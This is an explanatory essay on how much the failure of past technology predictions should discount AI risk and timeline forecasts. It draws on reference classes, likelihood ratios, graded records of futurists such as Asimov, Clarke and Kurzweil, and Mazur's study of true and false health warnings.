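# How much the failures of past technology prophecies should lower AI risk forecasts

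## What is the argument from failed prophecies?

The argument from failed prophecies is that earlier predictions about technology went wrong, so predictions about AI probably will too. People commonly use it to doubt two kinds of forecast. A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do any job a person can do. A risk forecast estimates how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Anyone who accepts the argument should lower the forecast's probability or push its date back, and the size of that adjustment is the discount. People who use the argument rarely say how big a discount they have in mind.

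Ronald Bailey (2023) gave a typical version of the argument in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Bailey was answering an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Bailey wrote that human beings are "terrible at foresight—especially apocalyptic foresight" and gave four examples. Two were the philosopher Bertrand Russell's odds on nuclear extinction and the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine. In the third, S. Dillon Ripley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 percent of animal species to die out before 2000. In the fourth, the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell predicted in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022, with results that might include human extinction. Bailey concluded that readers should be skeptical of fears about AI, but did not say how much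 to discount them.

Others argue from a single example. One Twitter thread argued that kings and queens once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to it in 2024. In *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), a panel at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once taken trains, electricity and much else for "the end of the world". That is a stretch. Victorian doctors did speculate that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers of the 1880s feared overhead wires after seeing one kill a lineman, but these were fears of local harm.

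The economist Tyler Cowen has asked, "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" He added that an honest answer can't look only at thinkers who are famous for getting big things right. Holden Karnofsky quotes the question in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* and explains the implied argument that perhaps people should doubt their ability to say anything meaningful about the far future, even if nobody can find the flaw in a particular argument about it.

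### Three versions

These writers are making different claims, and the claims need different evidence.

One version of the argument is that new technologies always frighten people. The summary line of The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) reads, "Dire predictions have accompanied every so-called dangerous advance". Niall Kitson's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) describes an overblown existential panic that comes with any new technology, and recalls that newspapers of the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" that could soon become "the monster in control". If people panic about every new technology, their panic over AI is little evidence about AI, but that doesn't make the panic mistaken. Kitson's example is also awkward for the argument, because a fear of computers taking control is a fear about AI. The newspapers were wrong about "soon",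 but whether computers could take control is still disputed, so the prediction can't yet be counted as a failure.

A second version of the argument is that doomsday predictions always fail, whatever the predicted cause. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, starts with statesmen who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, then moves through the Cold War to the rise of Japan, the rise of China and international terrorism. In Mueller's account, AI is what alarmists had left once the other threats subsided. Mueller sees a pattern in the people who predict catastrophe, and technology is almost incidental to it.

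Cowen's question rests on a broader version of the argument, that long-range forecasters are inaccurate about good news as well as bad. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argued that no one at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes to come, and that no one today can foresee the results of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Philip Ball (2026) makes the same criticism of AI insiders, arguing that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

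But if nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, nobody can be sure they will be fine. Alexander made this reply to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, pointing out that when people have absolutely no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon. Catastrophe can also be likely even if each scenario is unlikely, because there are many scenarios. Thirty distinct catastrophic scenarios with a 1 percent chance each add up to 30 percent if no two can happen together.

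Bailey argues that the pause letter's demand for confidence that AI's effects will be good amounts to demanding nearly perfect foresight, which humans lack. This objection is fair, but Bailey then endorses learning by trial and error, which also depends on a forecast that the errors will be small enough to learn from.

### The strongest version, premise by premise

A better argument than any of these relies on four terms. A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The base rate is how often that outcome occurred in the class. Taking the outside view means judging a case by the record of similar cases, while taking the inside view means judging it by its own details and mechanisms. A couple who expect their kitchen renovation to take six weeks because they have a careful plan are taking the inside view. Their neighbour, who asks how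 long other people's kitchens took, is taking the outside view and will usually make the more accurate estimate.

With those terms in hand, the argument runs like this:

1. The best starting point for judging an unfamiliar danger is the base rate in a suitable reference class.
2. Past warnings that a new technology would bring disaster on a huge scale form such a class, and warnings about AI belong in it.
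3. Disaster of the predicted size followed few of those warnings, or none.
4. Well-informed people made many of the failed warnings, with arguments that sounded good at the time. So a good-sounding argument is weak evidence of danger.
5. Nobody has shown a difference between AI and the earlier cases that would make the old record irrelevant.
6. So the probability of an AI catastrophe should stay near the low base rate until someone produces evidence of a better kind.

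The argument doesn't claim that prophecies always fail, so one true prophecy doesn't refute it. Premise 4 is important because it answers the natural reply that the arguments about AI are good ones. The sceptic can say that the arguments for earlier prophecies seemed good too. Premise 2 is the weakest, because a class that includes warnings about coffee and trains will give a very different base rate from one limited to scientists' warnings that their own field might kill everyone.

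The economist Robin Hanson makes the most forceful case for premise 5 in *This time is always different*, on Overcoming Bias. People who fear AI list ways in which it is new, such as that it will be smarter than us, might lie, and will change things faster. Hanson disputes some items on their list and accepts others, but replies that most big changes of the last few centuries were also unprecedented in some respect, so being unprecedented doesn't exempt AI from comparison with them. He wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad relative to their track record.

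Hanson's reference class is big changes rather than warnings about them, and Hanson focuses on what happened to regions that blocked a change. Hanson says this went quite badly on average, but also grants that each big change "probably does risk inducing huge losses". A reader could therefore accept a fairly high risk forecast and still agree with Hanson that a pause is a bad idea. Hanson's argument is about policy and has little bearing on how much to lower risk forecasts.

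### Alexander's objection, and the physicist who said "moonshine"

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander objects to premise 3. Some fears came to nothing, but others came true, and too few people feared dangers such as tobacco, lead in petrol and OxyContin until the harm was done. He asks how anyone knows that AI isn't more like those. To use the coffee story properly, a sceptic would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander describes that task as somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

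Alexander tries to rescue the argument with two readings of it, but sees problems with both. People who cite coffee might mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but the same people cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or they might mean that the world has never ended, but overpopulation was never supposed to kill everyone, and prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true (Alexander offers the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS). A commenter on Astral Codex Ten said a sceptical acquaintance would reply that nobody predicted those events far enough in advance to count as a long-range forecaster. That reply is reasonable, and it shows that the record of past prophecies depends heavily on who chooses the examples.

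How the examples were found also matters. Alexander gives the analogy of someone who argues that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. The tanks are weak evidence if they came up in a fair survey of both armies, but almost no evidence if the person went looking for points in Russia's favour, since any army is good at something. Bailey plainly chose the four cases to support the argument. The objection is weaker against Cowen, whose question asks for an unselected sample and who would presumably welcome one.

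Alexander then turns the objection against the other side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, likes to tell a story about Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. In September 1933 Rutherford told a British Association meeting that experiments had shown the hope of getting energy from split atoms to be "moonshine", in the wording of a cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). The next day the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and, on a London street corner, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the idea worked the first time anyone tried it, on December 2, 1942. Szilard later recalled that he had read an H. G. Wells novel that foretold atomic bombs, and that it had not occurred to him that the prophecy might come true.

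People who fear AI still tell this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI, adds Enrico Fermi's reaction. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then, when pressed, put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent.

Alexander had thought the Rutherford story a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, but then noticed that it has the same form as the coffee thread. It describes one eminent person who wrongly called something impossible, and leaves out everyone who was right to say so. Physicists, for example, have long dismissed perpetual motion machines, and nobody tells stories about it. Rutherford's mistake can at most refute someone who claims absolute certainty, and few people do. A sceptic who gives up the coffee story can fairly ask the other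 side to give up the Rutherford story.

### What a warning is worth

Alexander's demand for a fair count can be stated exactly using a prior and a likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability one would give a claim before counting the forecast or evidence under discussion. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior, written as odds, by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds that the claim is true.

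Suppose the prior probability that a technology is seriously dangerous is 2 percent, or odds of 2 to 98. An expert then warns about it, and such experts are four times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't. The warning raises the odds to 8 to 98, a probability of about 7.5 percent. If the expert was equally likely to warn either way, the probability stays at 2 percent.

The same calculation in whole numbers shows why lists of failures mislead. In this example, 20 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and two groups of people issue warnings.

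| | Dangerous technologies warned about (of 20) | Harmless technologies warned about (of 980) | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful warners (ratio of four) | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| Worthless warners (ratio of one) | 4 | 196 | 2% |

Each group makes 196 failed prophecies, so a journalist who collected only the failures could not tell the groups apart. Even the useful warners are wrong more than nine times in ten, because dangerous technologies are rare in this example. To tell the groups apart, the journalist would have to look at the dangers each group caught and missed, but Bailey's kind of list leaves those cases out.

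Suppose a listener moved from 2 percent to 7.5 percent because of a warning, then learns that the warner is worthless as a forecaster. The listener should go back to the prior of 2 percent, but not below it. Going lower would require a likelihood ratio under one, which means that people warn more often when there is no danger. (A ratio of one half would bring 2 percent down to about 1 percent.) One of Alexander's commenters on Astral Codex Ten followed the popular argument to the conclusion that if predicted disasters usually don't happen, and the disasters that do happen were usually unpredicted, then each new prediction of AI doom should make doom *less* likely. Hardly anyone believes that, but it would have to be true for old failures to count as positive evidence of safety.

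Another commenter offered a more sensible defence: most threats come to nothing when the people promoting them gain from being believed. The example is the travelling salesman in Herman Melville's story who frightens householders into buying lightning rods. This is a good rule. The salesman would warn of lightning in any weather, so the ratio described above is close to one. The householder can therefore ignore his warning, but still has to consider the risk of lightning.

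The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the prior, which the sceptic and the alarmed rarely share. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 20 percent after examining the mechanisms and the experiments has no reason to lower that estimate on learning that a famous prophet is unreliable, because it never relied on the prophet. Past failures can also set the base rate from which the prior comes, as they do in Hanson's argument. That is legitimate, but the same failures shouldn't then be counted in full again as evidence that today's forecasters can't be trusted.

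### Breakthroughs and disasters

The argument from failed prophecies often groups predictions about breakthroughs, such as Rutherford's, with predictions of disaster, such as Ehrlich's. The two should be kept separate because breakthrough predictions can fail in either direction. Enthusiasts promise machines that don't arrive, and eminent sceptics like Rutherford rule out machines that do. A record of broken promises is a reason to move a timeline forecast later, and a record of mistaken dismissals is a reason to move it earlier. Neither record is much evidence about whether the machine will be dangerous once it exists.

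A risk forecast with a date attached contains a timeline forecast. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that superhuman AI arrives within ten years, and a 20 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe soon after it arrives. The risk for the decade is about 10 percent. If the record of AI forecasting persuades this person to halve the chance of arrival, the risk for the decade falls to about 5 percent. The 20 percent is unchanged, and most of the risk removed from this decade is moved to later ones. Ball's complaint about the poor predictions of people in AI may well justify lowering the chance of arrival within the decade, but only a record of failed *disaster* warnings would justify lowering the 20 percent.

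Cowen distinguishes the arrival of a major technology from its consequences more clearly than most. In the Marginal Revolution post, he calls AI "a truly major, transformational technological advance" and is agnostic only about what comes afterwards.

For both kinds of forecast, Karnofsky accepts the charge that past forecasters were overconfident but rejects the charge that they were unable to predict anything interesting. An overconfident forecaster who says 95 percent and is right half the time still knows something, so a listener can usefully correct the number, which would not be possible if the forecaster knew nothing.

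### Four ways for a prophecy to fail

Even a fair count needs rules about what to count. A predicted disaster can fail to happen by its date for four different reasons. Katja Grace, who writes the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, has discussed AI warnings using the fable of the boy who cried wolf, which can illustrate all four.

A false alarm is a warning about a danger that never existed. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, claiming that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already checked and found that it couldn't. The sceptic needs failures of this kind, because they bear directly on whether the person giving the warning can tell danger from safety. These failures must still be weighed against that person's successes.

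A late arrival is an event that happens after the predicted date. It counts as a miss for a timeline forecast, and repeated misses in the same direction are a good reason to move the next date back. For a risk forecast, it is closer to a success, because the danger was real and people had longer to prepare. Since anyone can claim that a failed prediction is merely late, the label should be used only after the event has happened.

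An averted harm is a predicted disaster that did not happen because people acted on the warning. The warner deserves credit, but people tend to remember the warning as a mistake. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that people who deny climate change cite the ozone layer as a case of experts worrying over nothing, when governments had banned the chemicals that were destroying it. Averted harms are hard to establish, since nobody can rerun history without the warning. They also offer limited comfort about AI, because those dangers passed after people acted, and someone would have to act again. Mueller mocks the prophets of nuclear war but comes close to conceding that action mattered, explaining their failure partly by quoting a newspaper editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented nuclear war, the people who called for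 restraint were not simply wrong.

The last possibility, an unrealised chance, is a real risk that happened not to come about, as when the wolf passed through at night but took a sheep from the next valley. It is the hardest of the four to score. Grace argues that warnings are worth making even at low probabilities. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, it is worth responding to up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one attack. We should therefore expect most good warnings to come to nothing. Mueller finds this suspicious, because people who now give a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade can say they were "90 percent right" if everyone is still here.

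Both have a point, and the likelihood ratio shows how strong each point is. Suppose a reader starts at even odds between the view that a 10 percent warning was accurate and the view that there was no risk. A quiet decade was 90 percent likely on the first view and certain on the second, so it lowers the reader's confidence in the warner from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Mueller is right that one decade will not settle the question. But Grace also wants people to collect many of forecasters' predictions and score them, which tests their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If the same people issue ten separate 10 percent warnings and all ten come to nothing without anyone intervening, confidence in them drops to about 26 percent, and after thirty such warnings it drops to about 4 percent.

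## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Cowen asked for a count of past forecasts that doesn't start with people who became famous for being right. A few researchers and bloggers have tried to make one, and the forecasts they graded had hit rates from 3 percent to about 80 percent. Some of that spread reflects real differences between forecasters and fields, but a good deal of it comes from how strictly the forecasts were graded.

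### Three science fiction writers

In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, asked a small research group called Arb to check a sample of old predictions. Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. Karnofsky vaguely remembered that science fiction has a "Big Three", and a search for the phrase turned up Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched only their nonfiction, using 475 files of books, essays and interviews that covered about a third of it.

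Raters marked each prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. They also graded its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculation in line with current trends) to 5 ("prescient", with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The counts below cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The hit rates exclude predictions marked ambiguous or a near miss, and "difficult" means a grade of 4 or 5.

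| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky thinks the forecasting record of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein looks "fine", by which he means "mediocre" but not "hopeless". Asimov did best. In 1964 he correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He was wrong that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did badly, and several of his correct predictions were safe, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also predicted both that doctors would still be looking for a cure for the common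 cold and that they would have conquered it.

These numbers may be weak evidence of forecasting skill, because vague or easy predictions can count as much as harder ones. Arb gave Clarke full credit for a 1986 remark that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, although a grader noted that it is "almost too vague to mean anything". Arb also gave him credit for writing that "the future will be fun". The raters graded that prediction as very easy, but it adds as much to Clarke's 47 percent as his 1960 description of something like 3D printing.

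Readers of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong disputed some of Arb's grades. After one reader objected, Arb's data collector agreed to downgrade Heinlein's hit for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The same reader thought Arb was unfair to count Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years as a miss. Arb kept the grade because the surrounding passage describes frail old people retiring to the Moon. Later, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to regrade one of Asimov's articles on the same three-point scale. Arb and the model agreed on seven of the ten predictions they had both found.

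The difficulty grades are even less reliable. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on the rest, which would be strange if the scale measured only difficulty. The raters knew how the predictions had turned out, and it is hard to call a prediction "prescient" after it has failed. Another LessWrong reader suspected that the choice of writers biased the sample, since an author whose imagined futures soon looked silly might never have become one of the Big Three. This may have raised the sample's accuracy a little, though Heinlein still did poorly.

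### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

The programmer Dan Luu did a similar exercise in 2022 and formed a much lower opinion of futurists. Luu also avoided hand-picking futurists by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, and graded their predictions strictly as written. Most of them had made too few predictions that anyone could check. John Naisbitt's bestseller *Megatrends* reminded Luu of horoscopes, and most of the physicist Gerard O'Neill's predictions concern the year 2081.

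Luu gives accuracy percentages for only three forecasters. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google, got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7 percent. Patrick Dixon, author of the business book *Futurewise* (1998), got 8 of 79 right, or 10 percent, in its opening chapters. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent on the part of his *Visions* (1997) that Luu read before giving up.

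Luu blames bad forecasts on a habit of applying one big idea to every subject with only a "cocktail party" understanding of each. Kurzweil's big idea is that technological progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu found that the gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that a plot of life expectancy from 1950 shows roughly steady growth that tends to slow. By 2016 Kurzweil was giving 2029 as the date, eighteen years later than he first forecast.

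Dixon saw correctly that phone lines were getting cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that households would have many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Luu complains that none of these forecasters seriously studied their old errors, and that most used the same method in their next book.

People who knew their subject well did better. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004, and Luu scored them at 4.5 out of 9. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s gave no dates to score, but they correctly predicted that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system, and how Microsoft might lose control of it. This half of Luu's evidence is weaker because Luu picked the good forecasters from memory, as he acknowledges, which is the kind of selection Cowen warned about. Yegge was also predicting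 mostly five to ten years ahead, compared with Asimov's fifty.

Luu argues that Karnofsky judges the forecasts too generously. Luu would count a near miss as a miss, and would refuse to score a claim that something "may well" happen, since nothing could prove it wrong. Arb's counts don't separate near misses from ambiguous cases, but treating all of them as wrong lowers the share of correct predictions to 35 percent for Asimov, 40 percent for Clarke and 28 percent for Heinlein. Luu accepts that even after this correction, the three novelists were much more accurate than the professional futurists.

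The two also disagree about what the record means for forecasts of AI. Karnofsky expects today's forecasts to be better than Asimov's because some of today's forecasters have spent thousands of hours on them and have practised attaching probabilities to their beliefs. Luu replies that a probability is only as good as the knowledge behind it. One of the models Karnofsky relies on gives a probability of world-changing AI anywhere from 34 to 88 percent, depending on how much cheaper computing gets, and Luu thinks its author guessed that input. This objection is a good reason to distrust the model's precise output, but it is no reason to expect AI later than the model predicts. Luu considers even the 88 percent too low for a world in which computing is free.

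### How Kurzweil scored both 86 percent and 7 percent

Kurzweil's admirers often say that he has been right 86 percent of the time. Luu traced the figure to an article by Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. According to Diamandis, Kurzweil had made 147 predictions since the 1990s, of which 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 127. The article cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu retrieved the version from that time, and it is the same list that yielded 4 correct predictions out of 59.

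The two counts cover different numbers of predictions, but most of the disagreement must come from how the predictions were marked, and Luu's marking is very strict. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Neural networks were, but Luu marked the prediction wrong because it also included genetic algorithms. Anyone asking whether Kurzweil had foreseen something important would give him a lot of credit for that prediction. On the other hand, the few predictions Luu marked correct include one that the world economy would keep growing without a collapse, which took no special insight.

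A third assessment falls between these two. Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to grade the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. They judged about as many of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among his predictions for 2019, the false outnumbered the true by almost three to one, according to Karnofsky, who rates Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

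Even these marks don't give a single accuracy figure. Luu points out that the usual summary for 2019, with 12 percent "true", pools every vote, although the volunteers chose which predictions to skip. Averaging the votes on each prediction instead, 3 of the 105 round to "true" and 32 to "false". The other 70 fall in between, and graders could count them for or against Kurzweil depending on their sympathies. Diamandis's 86 percent isn't believable on any of these readings. But the 7 percent partly reflects Luu's standards, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the chance that Kurzweil's next prediction contains something true.

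### Collections of forecasts

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, became a founding text of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Once the century was over, Albright (2002) had a panel rate the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Muehlhauser (2016) describes the method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Eight experts independently scored each item from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "Bingo", 2 meant "Okay" and 3 meant "Not Yet". About 45 percent of the items averaged 2 or lower, and so counted as accurate.

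The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes. Of the four lowest-rated items, two involved human hibernation, and the others were mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, computers and communication stood out, with about 80 percent of the forecasts correct.

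Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, helps explain why. Someone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of progress would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and drugs, and too little in electronics. Kahn and Wiener were extrapolating in every field, and computing was the field where the trend held up. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts about computers, but it doesn't automatically carry over to forecasts about machine intelligence, where the early record is much worse.

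Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They said they probably accepted all but 5 to 10 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considers kinder interpretations of that sentence but rejects them because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 mean chances of 17 to 83 percent, so they must have thought each item on the main list more than 83 percent likely. Untrained people do better than this on general knowledge quizzes, where they are right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

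Other collections are larger but harder to use. Fye and colleagues assessed many published technology forecasts in 2013. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up restricted to forecasts of ten years or more, which Mullins carried out in 2018, aiming for at least 400 forecasts. Muehlhauser reviews the follow-up in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

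The problem is Mullins's scoring rule, which treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year and allowed a 30 percent margin on the timing. In 1978 someone forecast that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, which most people would call close, but Mullins counted the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55 percent in 1985. A 1975 forecast of which antennas would stand at three deep-space stations in 1985 failed by thirteen years because the antennas were already there in 1972. The rule makes no sense for a forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, because that forecast doesn't predict a first occurrence.

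Karnofsky reports overall accuracy rates of 76 percent and 37 percent for the forecasts in two further studies, one of which is Kott and Perconti's 2018 assessment of military technology forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. The more accurate group may have been twice as good at forecasting, or it may have chosen easier questions.

### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

Muehlhauser looked for a study that could settle how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, but didn't find one. Open Philanthropy's review gives seven reasons, the most serious of which is probably the lack of any baseline for how difficult the forecasts were. For example, three forecasters could each get exactly 10 of 20 predictions right, even if their predictions differed in how likely they seemed to well-informed people at the time.

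| Chance that informed people gave each prediction | Hits those people would have expected, of 20 | Actual hits | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 18 | 10 | 1/9 |

The three forecasters all have a 50 percent hit rate, but they differ greatly in skill. The first is excellent. When this person predicts something, a listener who gave it a 10 percent chance should raise that to 50 percent, which is a likelihood ratio of nine. The second forecaster's predictions are no more informative than a coin toss. The third's predictions are evidence against the events predicted, so a listener who was 90 percent sure of something should drop to 50 percent on hearing this person predict it.

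Nobody polled informed people in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's list, so we don't know which row of the table is closest to their 45 percent. Cheap global communication and hibernating humans were not obvious predictions, which suggests their result was better than the middle row, but that is a guess made with hindsight.

A perfect score can be just as uninformative. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 public bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people who expected something dramatic. This shows impressive judgment about other people's rash claims, but as Luu notes, a person who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Similarly, a sceptic who has correctly predicted for years that nothing drastic is about to happen with some technology would have the same record whether the technology was one year from success or would never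 succeed.

Muehlhauser also lists vague wording as a problem. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether they were right depends on what counts as reliable. They also expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If the early internet counts as such a facility, one could date its arrival to almost any decade, depending on how many users make access wide. Some forecasts are precise, such as a 1977 estimate that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, but they tend to concern quantities that someone already measures.

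Most long-range forecasters gave no probability, or used words like "possibly", which readers interpret very differently. So their calibration is unknown, except where someone can reconstruct it, as Muehlhauser did for Kahn and Wiener. Most also had little reason to care about calibration, because nobody had arranged to check their forecasts.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems. In a long-running study, he asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, so he could compare them with a random guesser. Tetlock has written that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the scores for Open Philanthropy and found that accuracy did decline, but less than that phrase suggests, and that the short-range forecasts were already poor. On forecasts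 of one or two years, the experts' stated probabilities missed the real frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. On longer ones, usually three to five years, they missed by about 16. The share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from roughly 16 percent to 13 percent. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published, and most of the questions concerned politics and economics, so the study is limited evidence about forecasts of technology decades ahead.

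### Which way the errors run

A hit rate doesn't show whether forecasters were too bold or too timid. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, offers its author's impressions after tracking down many old predictions. It says that educated opinion at any given time "almost always massively underestimates" what will become technically feasible. Futurists, it says, are much better at judging feasibility, but they often set their dates too early and show little ability to foresee a technology's social consequences or which products people will buy.

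These are impressions, but Arb's counts support the part about society. For the three writers in Karnofsky's tables combined, 51 percent of predictions about what technology would be able to do were right (110 of 216), compared with 35 percent of predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture (61 of 173). Each writer was less accurate on the second kind.

Products are hard to predict because people may not want a technology even if it works. Kay's example is fully automated grocery and department stores, which were technically feasible by 1998 but which shoppers didn't want. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* gives the example of airships. People had the idea in the seventeenth century and flew a prototype in the nineteenth, and in between many authors explained how airships would capture cities and sink navies. Airships were eventually built, but they were too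 fragile and expensive for nearly all the predicted uses.

When forecasters got dates wrong, they mostly expected technologies too early. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983, but the first working rover arrived in 1997. In 1986 he expected ordinary passengers to be flying at twice the speed of sound by 2019. Most of Kurzweil's misses were also too early. There are exceptions, such as Dixon's 1998 forecast that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, which they did long before then. Forecasters also failed to predict some developments at all, and hit rates don't reflect these omissions because they cover only predictions that were made.

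Some people err in the other direction by declaring a thing impossible or unlikely. Rutherford's "moonshine" is the best-known case. Asimov wrote a story in which nobody would ever climb Everest, and it was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had climbed it, according to Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future*. Clarke thought IMAX was unlikely ever to show ordinary feature films. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Ballmer's error counts against Luu's view that knowledge of the field makes forecasters more accurate, as Luu acknowledges, because Ballmer had as much inside information as the Microsoft executives who had foreseen the importance of the web.

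These examples have the same weakness as the Rutherford story, because nobody collects the claims of impossibility that held up, such as Heinlein's claim about time travel.

Correcting for the usual direction of past errors can still produce bad forecasts, as it did for O'Neill. Writing around 1980, he studied earlier futurists more carefully than anyone else on Luu's list and concluded that they had overestimated social change and underestimated technology, above all spaceflight. He adjusted his own forecasts in the opposite direction. He predicted that satellites would be beaming power to Earth by 2000, dismissed ground-based solar power as a "myth", and expected many space colonies to exist by about 2010, with new ones under construction every year.

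## How often were past warnings about technology false alarms?

Karnofsky, Luu and Muehlhauser graded forecasts of what technology would do and when. Deciding how much to discount risk forecasts requires a count of past warnings instead, ideally from a list made before anyone knew which warnings would prove right. Edward Lawless, an American researcher, compiled something close to such a list in the 1970s.

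Lawless and his team looked for episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. They found more than 200 and studied 45 in detail. Lawless published a book about them in 1977. The team left out transport accidents, industrial fires, mine disasters and almost everything to do with government security, but they included the Dugway sheep kill of 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground for nerve agents in Utah.

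### Mazur's verdicts

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur revisited 31 of Lawless's cases, all health warnings from 1948 to 1971. They included alarms about DDT, nuclear weapons tests, the sweetener cyclamate and the birth control pill. Of the 31 warnings, 18 pointed to a real health threat and 13 did not, according to a review of the same title from Resources for the Future, whose press published the book.

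Forty-two percent of the warnings were false alarms. That is far too few to say that warnings about technology are reliably wrong, but enough that nobody should believe a warning just because it made the newspapers.

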